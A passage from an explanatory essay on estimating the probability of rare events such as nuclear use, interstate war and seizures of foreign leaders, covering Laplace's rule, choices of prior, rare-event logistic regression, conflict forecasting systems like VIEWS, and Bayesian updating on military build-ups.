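Another defect of the rule is that, when the record is a stretch of time, the estimate depends on how that time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake in ten years, where the aim is to estimate the chance of one in the next ten. Treating the decade as a single trial gives 1/3. If each year is a trial instead, the chance that the next year is quiet is 11/12, followed by 12/13 for the year after that, and so on up to 20/21. These multiply to 11/21, so the chance of an earthquake is 10/21, or about 48%. Using months gives almost 50%.

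The two seismologists disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Before anyone looks at the record, a uniform prior on the chance per decade implies a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade, while a uniform prior on the chance per year implies a 91% chance.

A leader can order an attack on any day, so time doesn't divide naturally into separate trials. Sevilla and Erdil therefore treat time as continuous, with events arriving independently at a constant rate of λ per year. The number of events then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly S events in T years is (λT)^S × e^(−λT) / S!. The chance of no events (S = 0) is e^(−λT).

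They still need a prior for λ, and they require it to be the same whether the forecaster measures time in years or months. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets that condition. It gives rates between 0.001 and 0.01 the same weight as rates between 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying it by the Poisson formula leaves weights proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT). The forecaster then averages e^(−λt), the chance of no event in the next t years, over those weights:

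P(no event) = ∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

These integrals run from zero to infinity. The units cancel because only the ratio t/T appears in the result.

With S = 0, the formula fails because it gives a 100% chance that the event never happens. The 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and those rates are always consistent with a record of no events. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one *virtual success*, an imaginary event, which makes the chance of no event (1 + t/T)^(−1). Laplace's rule approaches the same value as the forecaster divides time into shorter intervals. Sevilla and Erdil add the virtual event for every value of S, making the exponent −(S+1), because adding it only when S = 0 would produce the same forecast from a record with no events as from a record with one.

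That exponent applies when the forecaster fixed the observation period in advance. Often the period starts at the first known event because there are no earlier records. That event was then certain to be in the sample and is no evidence about the rate, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out and the exponent goes back to −S.

For the seizure of sitting leaders, adding the virtual event roughly doubles the estimate. Applying the past rate of one seizure in 76 years unchanged gave a 1.3% chance for the following year. With a fixed period and S = 1, the new rule gives 1 − (1 + 1/76)^(−2), or 2.6%.

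### Nuclear use since 1945

For nuclear weapons, T is 81.3 and S is 0. The chance that they will be used in war over the next year is 1 − 1/(1 + 1/81.3), or 1.2%. Over the next ten years, it is 1 − 1/(1 + 10/81.3), or 11%.

Starting the count just after Nagasaki leaves out the only two uses of nuclear weapons in war. A forecaster could include both by starting in July 1945, when the United States first tested a bomb. The rule then gives 3.6% for the next year. But the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki three days apart, as Yamaguchi (2026) recounts in *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*. If uses arrived independently at two per 81 years, the chance of a second one within three days of the first would be about 1 in 5,000. Both attacks belonged to one campaign, and counting them as one event gives 2.4%. Leaving them out is also defensible, since in 1945 only one country had the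 bomb and nobody could retaliate.

A different standard prior halves the estimate. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed a way to choose priors so that the answer is the same whether the forecaster works with the rate λ or the average gap between events, 1/λ. For a Poisson process, his method gives a prior proportional to 1/√λ, which has the same effect as adding half a virtual event. The estimated chance of nuclear use falls to 0.6% for the next year and 5.6% for the next ten years.

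It is hard to say which of the two is right. After S events in time T, any prior proportional to λ^(a−1) gives a chance of no event in the next t equal to (1 + t/T)^(−(S+a)), where a is the number of virtual events. These forecasts are the same whether time is measured in years or months, so the dependence on time units that led Sevilla and Erdil to replace Laplace's rule is no reason to prefer one value of a over another. With S = 0, the chance of an event in the next year is roughly a/81.3, so doubling a roughly doubles the forecast.

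Statisticians who want to avoid priors often use the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on p, its chance per trial. This is because the chance of n trials without the event is (1−p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, 81 years without nuclear use give an upper bound of about 3.7% a year.

A bound of this kind is a poor substitute for a forecast, even for someone who wants to be cautious. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) report that Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the rate of false alarms gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound made the disease look less likely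 because it assumed more false alarms. A government that took 3.7% as the chance of an enemy nuclear strike could make a worse mistake, because overstating that danger strengthens the case for striking first.

### Why the prior matters so much

A record with no events is good evidence against high rates but nearly useless for telling low rates apart. If the true rate of nuclear use were 4% a year, the chance of getting through 81.3 years without one would be about 4%. At 0.1% a year it would be 92%, and at 0.01% it would be 99%. The last two rates differ tenfold but make the record almost equally likely, so any strong preference between them has to come from the prior.

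The choice of prior quickly matters less as the number of recorded events grows. Sevilla and Erdil estimate, as of mid-2022, the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. With only the last three such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives 62%, and adding a virtual event raises this to 77%. With the last 14, which go back to 1906, the figures are 56% and 58%. For the about 133 US interventions in Latin America, adding or removing half a virtual event would change the estimated rate by less than half a percent.

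Estimating a rate from zero events is a problem in other fields too. Semkow (2023), who studied detectors that record no counts, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and compared several priors instead. Winkler and colleagues concluded that priors meant to express ignorance aren't neutral when the count is zero. Some also imply beliefs that nobody holds. For example, a uniform prior on the yearly chance of nuclear use makes a chance above 50% as likely as one below it.

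### Starting from what you know

An *informative prior* uses knowledge from outside the record. Winkler and colleagues give the example of an X-ray dye that caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no reactions. Yet Laplace's rule would put the next patient's risk at 1/169, or 0.59%, about four times the risk of the old dye. Winkler and colleagues instead started from the old dye's rate, with plenty of uncertainty around it, and got 0.022%.

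For rare decisions, you can adjust Laplace's rule to start from your own guess of the probability. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, Steinhardt supposes that no US president had ever resigned. After n presidents without a resignation, Laplace's rule gives the next a 1/(n+2) chance of resigning, so it would have given George Washington an absurd 50% chance. Steinhardt instead uses 1/(n + 1/π), where π is his guess for the first president, 25%. After 45 presidents without a resignation, the chance for the next is 1/49, compared with 1/47 from Laplace's rule.

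Steinhardt's formula is a special case of one from Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, who wanted to forecast when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. If the chance in the first trial was 1/N, and the prior is worth v virtual successes, then after n trials without the event the chance in the next is

P = 1/(N + n/v)

A smaller v makes the estimate fall faster as trials pass without the event. Davidson calls the result *semi-informative* because it uses common sense and reference classes to set N but ignores most of what is known about the case itself.

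Suppose someone in August 1945 had given a 10% chance of another nuclear attack within a year. With v = 1, the estimate today would be 1/(10 + 81.3), or 1.1%. A starting guess of 2% leads to 0.76%, and one of 0.1% leads to 0.09%. Starting at 50% instead of 10% hardly changes the result, because 81 years without an attack count for much more than either guess. A guess of 0.1% barely moves because 81 years is far too short to test it. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of nuclear use well below 1 in 1,000 is relying on a theory about why leaders refrain, which the years since 1945 can't confirm.

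The starting guess is also easy to skew. It should reflect what a sensible person would have thought in 1945, but the forecaster choosing it knows how the next 81 years turned out. It helps somewhat to take the guess from a wider reference class, for instance from how often states that used a new weapon in one war used it again in the next.

### Leaving room for "never"

Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the event never happening, however long the quiet record. After 81 quiet years, it gives only an even chance that the next 82 will be quiet too. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested fixing this by putting half of the prior on the event being impossible and spreading the other half uniformly over p. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) examine his proposal in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*.

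If the event is possible and its yearly probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of 81 quiet years in a row is 1/82, compared with 1 if the event is impossible. The record therefore multiplies the odds that the event is impossible by 82, which raises that probability from 50% to 82/83. This leaves a 1/83 probability that the event is possible, in which case Laplace's rule gives a 1/83 chance of it happening next year. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 0.015%, or 1/(n+2)² after n quiet years.

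That is about 80 times lower than the estimate without "never", and it should not be taken seriously for nuclear use. Haldane's rule also depends heavily on the choice of trial. Using months instead of years lowers the chance over the next year to 0.0012%, whereas Laplace's rule gives about 1.2% either way. Haldane's rule implies that if an event is possible, it would probably have happened early, so a long record without one shifts most of the probability to "never".

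The result is milder when the alternative to "never" is more realistic. Under the 2% starting guess, 81 quiet years had a 38% chance. If 10% of the prior is on "never", about what Davidson gave to his own event being impossible, those quiet years raise that 10% to 23%, and the forecast for next year falls from 0.76% to 0.59%.

Whether "never" deserves any weight depends on the event. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of an unproved statement about prime numbers that holds for every even number anyone has checked. Such a statement may well have no exceptions. For nuclear weapons, "never" would mean that no future leader of any nuclear power will use one, or that governments will get rid of the weapons before one does.

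| Method | Chance of nuclear use in the next year | In the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3.7% | 31% |
| One virtual event | 1.2% | 11% |
| First-year chance of 2% | 0.76% | 7.1% |
| Half a virtual event (Jeffreys) | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| First-year chance of 2%, with 10% on "never" | 0.59% | 5.5% |
| Haldane's rule, yearly trials | 0.015% | 0.13% |

The estimates for next year, excluding the upper bound and Haldane's rule, differ by a factor of two. That is close enough to be useful for an event with a count of zero, though a much lower starting guess would widen the gap.

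### Is the rate constant?

All of these formulas assume that the rate never changes and that one event has no effect on the timing of the next. We have no data on nuclear use that could test either assumption, but we do have data on wars. In the 1940s the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars begin around the world at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war started every 1.91 years on average. The gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate, which would produce a fit at least this poor by chance about 13% of the time.

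Even the "long peace" after 1945 could be due to chance. Clauset counted 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In simulations where nothing about war changed, a stretch at least that peaceful occurred 62% of the time. The pattern would have to last about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

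This is weaker support for a constant rate than it sounds, because 64 years with half as many large wars aren't enough to show whether the rate fell or stayed the same. Clauset acknowledges this, ruling out only a dramatic shift, and suggests that Europe may have grown more peaceful while other regions grew less so. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, detected changes in how deadly wars were around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Those changes could be real even if wars kept starting at the same rate.

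A forecaster who suspects that an era has ended may restart the count, but when there have been no events, this raises the estimate. Counting nuclear use only since the Soviet Union broke up gives 2.8% for the next year, more than twice the estimate from the full period. Counting only since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 gives 17%. The estimates rise only because the forecaster has discarded quiet years, which gives the virtual event more weight. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

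It is better to keep the old years but give them less weight. If a forecaster gives each year before the invasion a quarter of the weight of a year since, the 76.5 earlier years count as 19, the total is about 24, and the estimate is 4%. The one-quarter weight is a guess, but other people can see it and dispute it.

### Conflicts come in clusters

A constant rate for the whole world doesn't imply a constant rate for any two countries. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between the end of one conflict and the start of the next between the same two countries, from 1816 to 2014. They counted threats and displays of force as well as wars. A constant rate would produce an exponential distribution of gaps, but these gaps followed a power law, with many more very short and very long ones. On the fitted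 curve, which covers gaps from about 250 days to 55 years, one-year gaps are roughly 20 times as common as ten-year gaps.

Pooling hostile pairs with friendly ones could produce such a pattern even if every pair had its own constant rate. Okamoto and colleagues therefore looked separately at seven pairs with at least 20 gaps each, such as India and Pakistan. A power law was plausible for all seven, and they could rule out an exponential distribution for three: China and the United States, Iran and Iraq, and Russia and the United States. In those three pairs, a recent clash seems to make another one soon more likely. The full sample also leaves out pairs that never fought again, so it can't show how often a conflict was the last.

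When Okamoto and colleagues ignored which countries were involved and split the two centuries into five eras, the timing of conflicts within each era again looked close to random, as Richardson had said. The two results are compatible because mixing many separate sequences, each with its own bursts, produces a stream with little visible pattern. The world wars were the exception, since alliances pulled many pairs of countries into fighting at once. A constant rate is therefore a fair assumption when forecasting whether a war will start somewhere this year, but a poor one when forecasting whether a particular leader will attack a particular neighbour this year.

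Nuclear risk is probably concentrated in the same way. Suppose one year in ten contains a serious crisis between nuclear powers, and the chance that a nuclear weapon is used in a calm year is 0.2%. If the average is 1.2% a year, the chance in a crisis year must be about 10%, roughly eight times the average.

As with the hostile neighbours, the forecaster can count crises instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has come through about eight since 1945 without nuclear use. Each crisis is a natural trial, so the result of Laplace's rule no longer depends on how the forecaster divides up time. The rule gives a 1/(8+2), or 10%, chance that the next crisis will end in nuclear use. But it also implies that the first crisis had a 50% chance of doing so. If the forecaster starts from 5% instead, Davidson's formula gives 1/(20+8), or 3.6%. The starting guess matters more here than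 when counting years, because eight crises are far weaker evidence than 81 years appear to be.

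## How much do the circumstances and the leader change the rate?

Counting calm years and crises separately gives two rates. A forecaster could divide the record again by whether the countries share a border, and again by who leads them, but with so few events, most groups would soon contain none. A regression model avoids this by estimating each factor's effect from all the cases at once.

### From one rate to many

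*Logistic regression* is the usual model for an event that either happens or doesn't. It adds up the effects of the factors on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

Each x records a fact about the case, such as 1 for a shared border and 0 for none. Each β is a coefficient estimated from past cases, and the intercept, β0, is the log odds when every x is zero. Suppose β0 is −6, a shared border adds 2 to the log odds, and a territorial dispute adds 1.5. Two countries with neither have a 0.25% chance of war in a year. With a shared border, the chance is 1.8%, and with both it is 7.6%.

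The model can give a rate for a combination of circumstances that has hardly ever occurred, because it estimates the effect of a border from every pair of countries that shares one. To do this, it assumes that a border multiplies the odds by the same amount (here e², or about 7.4) in every case, whether or not the countries also have a territorial dispute.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, examined how well this works for war. Their data covered every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 cases, 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Most of the rest were pairs with almost no dealings with each other, such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia.

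### Why the estimates come out too low

Ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the chance of a rare event. If all pairs of countries were lined up from friendliest to most hostile, the wars would be mostly at the hostile end. Thousands of peaceful pairs show clearly how hostile two countries can be without fighting. But if there are only five wars, the least hostile pair that fought is probably more hostile than some pairs that could have fought. The model therefore puts the boundary between peace and war too far toward the hostile end.

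For a simple model with n cases and an average probability π̄, King and Zeng approximate the resulting error in the intercept as (π̄ − 0.5)/(nπ̄(1 − π̄)). When events are rare, this is close to −0.5 divided by the number of events. The estimated odds are therefore about 10% too low with five wars, while the error is negligible with 1,042.

The figure of 1,042 is misleading because a war among several countries that lasts several years contributes many cases. The Correlates of War project counts 38 wars between states since 1946, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012), the sociologist Paul Allison stresses that the number of events matters, not their share of the data. With only 20 events, estimates can be substantially biased even in a sample of 100,000 cases. He told a reader who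 had two events among 214 cases, "With only 2 events, you really can't do anything useful." He also cites a rule of thumb of at least ten events per coefficient, by which 38 wars would support three coefficients, or four if the rule is relaxed slightly.

Treating the estimated coefficients as exact is a separate error. Suppose the model estimates a pair's log odds at −4, a 1.8% chance, but −5 (0.67%) and −3 (4.7%) are just as plausible. Those two alternatives average 2.7%. Accounting for the uncertainty raises the forecast because, for a rare event, an increase in log odds adds more to the probability than an equal decrease subtracts.

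King and Zeng provide corrections for both errors. Allison recommends a similar, more widely available method invented by the statistician David Firth. It amounts to using Jeffreys's prior, the same prior that added half a virtual event to the record of nuclear use. It also works when a factor predicts the outcome perfectly, as the combination of US drug charges and nearby American forces did when Noriega was the only precedent for Maduro. Ordinary logistic regression would have pushed the coefficient for that combination toward infinity and the forecast for Maduro toward 100%. Firth's method gives a finite answer, but an answer based on one case is still unreliable.

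### Keep every war and a little of the peace

Since nearly all the information is in the wars, King and Zeng recommend collecting data on every war but only a random sample of the peaceful cases. Sampling more than two to five peaceful cases per war rarely adds much. This approach can save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data, which researchers can spend on things that are hard to measure, such as how leaders saw the dispute.

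A sample built this way makes war look far too common, but only the intercept needs correcting:

corrected intercept = β0 − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here β0 is the intercept estimated from the sample, τ (tau) is the share of all cases in which the event happened, and ȳ is its share in the sample. Suppose a researcher keeps the 1,042 cases of war and draws 1,042 peaceful ones. Then ȳ is 0.5, so ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 1. With τ at 0.00343, (1 − τ)/τ is about 291, and its logarithm is 5.67. Subtracting 5.67 from the intercept divides every pair's odds of war by 291. This lowers a 50% chance of war in the sample to 0.34%, and a 95% chance to about 6%.

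A list of only interventions, like Gigafact's, can't be corrected this way because it has no peaceful cases. The peaceful cases must also come from the same population as the wars. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from the whole country, because the patients also differ in that they sought care. A comparison between famous crises that ended in war and obscure pairs of countries at peace would have the same flaw.

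### What forecasting systems do well

King and Zeng's 0.34% covers wars that had been going on for years as well as new ones. Current forecasting systems are much better at predicting that a war will continue than that one will start.

The best-known forecasting system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Each month it forecasts battle deaths up to three years ahead from past violence, politics, economic conditions, climate and geography. According to PRIO (2025), it correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Its forecast for 2026 put Ukraine first, with 28,300 deaths, followed by Palestine and Israel with 7,700 and Sudan with 4,300, all of which were already at war. Its top ten did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel went to war with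 on February 28, 2026.

Seven out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because wars tend to continue from one year to the next, so last year's list would also be a good guess. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), who organised a VIEWS forecasting contest, report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most entries in the previous contest did worse than a forecast of no change in deaths. In the new contest, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO reported in February 2025 that every team was behind a benchmark called Conflictology, which treats the death tolls of a recent 12-month period as equally likely forecasts.

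Recent history is a poor guide when wars end. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. For 2023, the average error of Conflictology, which forecasts from recent history, was more than twice that of forecasting no deaths anywhere. The team's own best-known entry, a single model for the whole area, had errors 1% to 12% lower than the forecast of no deaths in each year from 2018 to 2023. Those margins are small partly because fewer than 0.4% of squares have any deaths in an average month, and the team's simulations suggest the improvement is real. Their models later ranked first among the contest's entries at this level of detail.

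*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) also confirms how much forecasting skill comes from data on past violence. It describes a model that uses only this data and nearly matches the best version of VIEWS over 36 months. The model's AUC was 0.93, which means it had a 93% chance of giving a randomly chosen case with conflict a higher risk than a randomly chosen case without, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average precision was only 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of its warnings proved right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for giving one. A model can rank places very well and still give mostly false alarms when conflict is rare.

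Relying on past violence also makes forecasts imprecise. On the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses this example to introduce a rival model, which predicted 8 such squares, so the example may not be typical. But Mittermaier and colleagues also found their models better at predicting where people would die than when.

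### The hard problem of new wars

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how quickly past violence stops being useful for prediction. The chance that deaths resume in a given month is close to 40% just after a conflict stops, but about 0.2% after ten years of peace. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the last one, so a model can do well overall and still fail to predict the start of violence in a peaceful country.

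Mueller and Rauh trained models on past violence, on more than 4 million news articles, and on both, then tested how well each model predicted the next month's outbreaks. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Information used | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten years without battle deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For countries long at peace, forecasts based on past violence were barely better than guessing. News coverage improved the forecasts because it changed before the fighting began. The share of stories about terrorism nearly doubled, while stories about trade and the economy became less common.

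A model with a good AUC still gives many false alarms when the event is rare. *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (2016) describes a model that catches almost 90% of new civil wars but wrongly flags 20% of peaceful years. Civil wars begin in about 2% of country-years, so the model gives about 12 warnings for every war it catches. If civil wars were a tenth as common, the same catch and false-alarm rates would produce about 112 warnings for every war caught.

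New wars are still hard to forecast in 2026. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, call past violence by far the strongest predictor of conflict but note that it can't predict newly emerging conflict. Wannefors, Frank and Schincariol (2026) argue that forecasters have neglected the difference between close calls and crises that end in war.

These systems also mostly forecast civil conflict. Clauset and colleagues count 191 civil wars since 1946, five times the number of wars between states. A forecaster can use VIEWS to judge whether fighting in Sudan will continue, but its 2026 forecast for Venezuela would have done little to help predict an American raid on Caracas.

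### Does machine learning beat logistic regression?

Mueller and Rauh's best model was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has died in battle in the past year. Unlike a simple logistic regression, a random forest can account for factors that matter only in some circumstances without being told which ones. For example, news coverage is most useful for prediction once a country has been peaceful for years.

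Whether this helps to predict civil wars has been disputed since Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data* that random forests did far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) reexamined that study and several others in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* and found that information from the test data had leaked into the models. Muchlinski and colleagues, for instance, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than decades-old logistic regressions.

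Whether a flexible model predicts better than logistic regression seems to depend on the amount of data. Mittermaier and colleagues had more than 4 million monthly observations, and logistic regression did two to three times worse than their tree-based models at predicting which squares would have deaths. Yearly data on civil wars contain far fewer events, so a flexible model can more easily fit patterns that are only chance. Data on leaders ordering unusual attacks are even scarcer, so a logistic regression with two or three factors and Firth's correction is probably the better choice.

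Adding more causes to a forecast may not improve it either. Mittermaier and Gottwick predicted communal violence in West Africa from climate, government and past violence. Climate and government each improved a model that left out past violence, but made no real difference to one that included it. They suggest that past violence already reflects the effects of the other causes.

### What is known about leaders

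Most of these models leave out who governs, yet the same country can behave very differently after a change of leader. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2014) studied the biographies of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

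In *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, Gelpi and Feaver (2002) found that between 1816 and 1992 the United States started fewer disputes when more members of the government and Congress were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. A forecaster would therefore need to estimate separately whether a leader will threaten force and how much force he will use.

Constraints at home matter too. In "Strongmen and Straw Men" (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that civilian dictatorships with a powerful elite were no more belligerent than democracies. She expected more aggression from military juntas, whose officers are readier to use force, and from personal dictators, who are hard to restrain or remove.

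In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, contrary to the common claim that leaders start wars to save their jobs. In their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they found that leaders who feared a coup or a revolt were more likely to fight than those who expected to leave through an election.

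This evidence is hard to turn into a multiplier for one leader because countries do not choose leaders at random. Suppose dangerous countries attack someone in 10% of years and safe countries in 1%, whoever is in charge. If former soldiers spend 80% of their years in office governing dangerous countries, and civilians only 20%, then former soldiers will attack in 8.2% of their years and civilians in 2.8%. Former soldiers would seem about three times as aggressive, but the difference would come entirely from the countries they govern.

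Researchers have looked for cases in which chance determined who led. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Killing an autocrat made a move toward democracy 13 percentage points more likely, and assassinations changed the intensity of small conflicts. In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) used accidents of birth, such as the sex of a monarch's firstborn child, to compare European queens with kings, and found that states took part in more wars under queens. These studies are good evidence that leaders matter, but neither isolates the effect of a trait such as military service.

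A leader's trait can improve a forecast even if it doesn't cause the leader to attack. If former rebels attack more often only because they govern unstable countries, knowing that a leader is a former rebel helps a forecaster who knows nothing else, but it stops helping once the model includes the instability. A forecaster who multiplied a rate for unstable countries by another for former rebels would then count the same risk twice.

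### One leader's short record

A leader's own past acts are more direct evidence than a biography, but there are few of them. Suppose leaders average 0.05 unusual military acts a year, and a particular leader has committed one in two years. That leader's record alone gives a rate of 0.5 a year, while ignoring it gives 0.05.

*Partial pooling* blends the two. It starts with a prior describing how rates vary among leaders, usually a gamma distribution, which gives a rate of λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and has an average of a/b. With a = 0.5 and b = 10 years, the average is 0.05. Multiplying this prior by the Poisson formula for S acts in T years gives another gamma distribution, with a + S in place of a and b + T in place of b. This leader's estimated rate is therefore

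(a + S)/(b + T) = (0.5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.125 a year

The prior counts as half an act in ten years, and the leader's own record of one act in two years is added to it. The group average therefore gets a weight of 10/12 and the leader's own rate a weight of 2/12. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, the chance of at least one more act in the next year is 1 − (12/13)^1.5, or 11%. For a new leader with no record, the chance of at least one act is 4.7%.

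The result depends heavily on b, which sets how much leaders differ. If leaders are nearly alike, one act is probably due to chance and should hardly change the estimate. If most leaders never do such things and a few do them often, a leader who has acted once is probably one of the few. All three priors in the table average 0.05 acts a year.

| How much leaders differ | a | b, in years | Rate after one act in two years | Rate after ten years without one |
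|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 5 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| A good deal | 0.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Enormously | 0.1 | 2 | 0.275 | 0.008 |

A forecaster can estimate b from the records of many leaders. For leaders who averaged 0.2 acts each over four years in office, the variance of their counts would be about 0.2 if they all had the same rate, 0.28 if b were 10, and 0.6 if b were 2. But when most leaders have a count of zero, one or two very active ones can change the estimate a lot.

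The estimate also depends on which leaders are grouped together. Pooling an American president with the prime ministers of small countries would lower it for reasons unrelated to the president's character. American presidents make a better group, though a much smaller one. They seized one sitting foreign leader from 1950 to 2025, or 0.013 a year. When US forces seized Maduro, Trump had been in office for about five years in total. With b at 10 years, his estimated rate of such seizures becomes 1.13/15, or 0.075 a year. With b at 100, it is 0.022. Anyone who thought after the raid that Trump would probably seize another leader was assuming that presidents differ enormously, or relying on evidence other than the count.

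### Separating the leader from the circumstances

One act in two years says less about a leader who spent them in a dangerous crisis. To allow for this, a forecaster can estimate a multiplier, meaning how many times more often this leader acts than an average leader would in the same position. If an average leader would have committed E acts over the period, a prior with a = 0.5 gives

multiplier = (0.5 + S)/(0.5 + E)

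In ordinary circumstances, an average leader commits 0.05 acts a year, so E is 0.1 over two years. One act in that time gives a multiplier of 2.5 and a forecast of 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 acts a year, as found above. If the leader instead faced a crisis in which an average leader would have committed 0.2 acts a year, E is 0.4 and the same act gives a multiplier of only 1.7. The forecast is then 0.33 acts a year if the crisis continues, or 0.083 if it ends and the average falls back to 0.05.

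A logistic regression can supply the average leader's rate, as long as it leaves out the past act used to adjust that rate for a particular leader. VIEWS and similar systems use recent violence to make their forecasts, so an attack last year will already have raised this year's forecast. Multiplying that forecast by a figure based on the same attack would count the attack twice.

The calculation also assumes that a leader's multiplier stays constant over time. If a leader grows more willing to take risks, as many observers think Vladimir Putin did, the early quiet years make the estimate too low. The forecaster can give those years less weight, as with the older years in the nuclear record.

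## How should threats and military preparations change the estimate?

A rate adjusted for the leader and the circumstances still leaves out this week's news. When a president threatens a country and sends an aircraft carrier towards it, an attack becomes more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Suppose the base rate gives a 2% chance of an attack in the next six months, and a military build-up is 20 times as likely before an attack as in a dispute that stays peaceful. The prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives new odds of 0.408, or a probability of 0.408/1.408, about 29%.

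Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 disputes, 20 end in an attack, and every attacker builds up forces first. A build-up also occurs in 5% of the other 980 disputes, or 49. So 20 of the 69 build-ups lead to an attack. Most of the build-ups, like most warnings from conflict models, are false alarms.

### When leaders bluff

The likelihood ratio for a warning sign such as a military build-up depends mainly on how often the sign appears when no attack follows. Even if a build-up preceded every attack, its ratio would be 1 divided by the share of disputes without an attack that also had a build-up. If that share is 5%, the ratio is at most 20. If leaders often mass forces to win concessions and the share is 25%, the ratio is at most 4, which would raise a 2% chance of attack to at most about 7.5%.

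Many real military build-ups do not lead to an attack. In May 2019 the Trump administration sent the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* towards Iran as a warning, and no strike followed, although Trump called one off at the last minute that June. The same ship returned in January 2026, and about a month later the United States was at war with Iran. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 but did not invade, then massed them again before invading in February 2022.

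A leader who builds up forces may also be undecided. When reporters asked Trump in February 2026 why a second carrier was heading for the Middle East, he replied, "In case we don't make a deal, we'll need it", according to the German broadcaster DW. If he meant it, no observer could have known whether he was bluffing, because that depended on Iran's answer. A build-up also makes an attack easier to order, which accounts for part of the rise in probability even if the build-up reveals nothing about the leader's intentions.

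The absence of a build-up is evidence against an attack only if the attack would need one. Sentinel's *US bombs Iran, India again rejects water treaty* (2025) describes how the seven B-2 bombers that struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 took off from Missouri and refuelled in the air. The United States used 125 aircraft to bomb the three sites, but a single night of bombing still needs far less preparation than a campaign of several weeks. An observer who saw no carriers near Iran could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the chance of a long war by a lot, and of a short strike by much less.

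### Signs that cost something

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. The leader can sink costs by paying for preparations up front, whether or not war follows, or tie his hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Either one separates serious leaders from bluffers only if the expense or the risk of embarrassment deters bluffers from doing the same.

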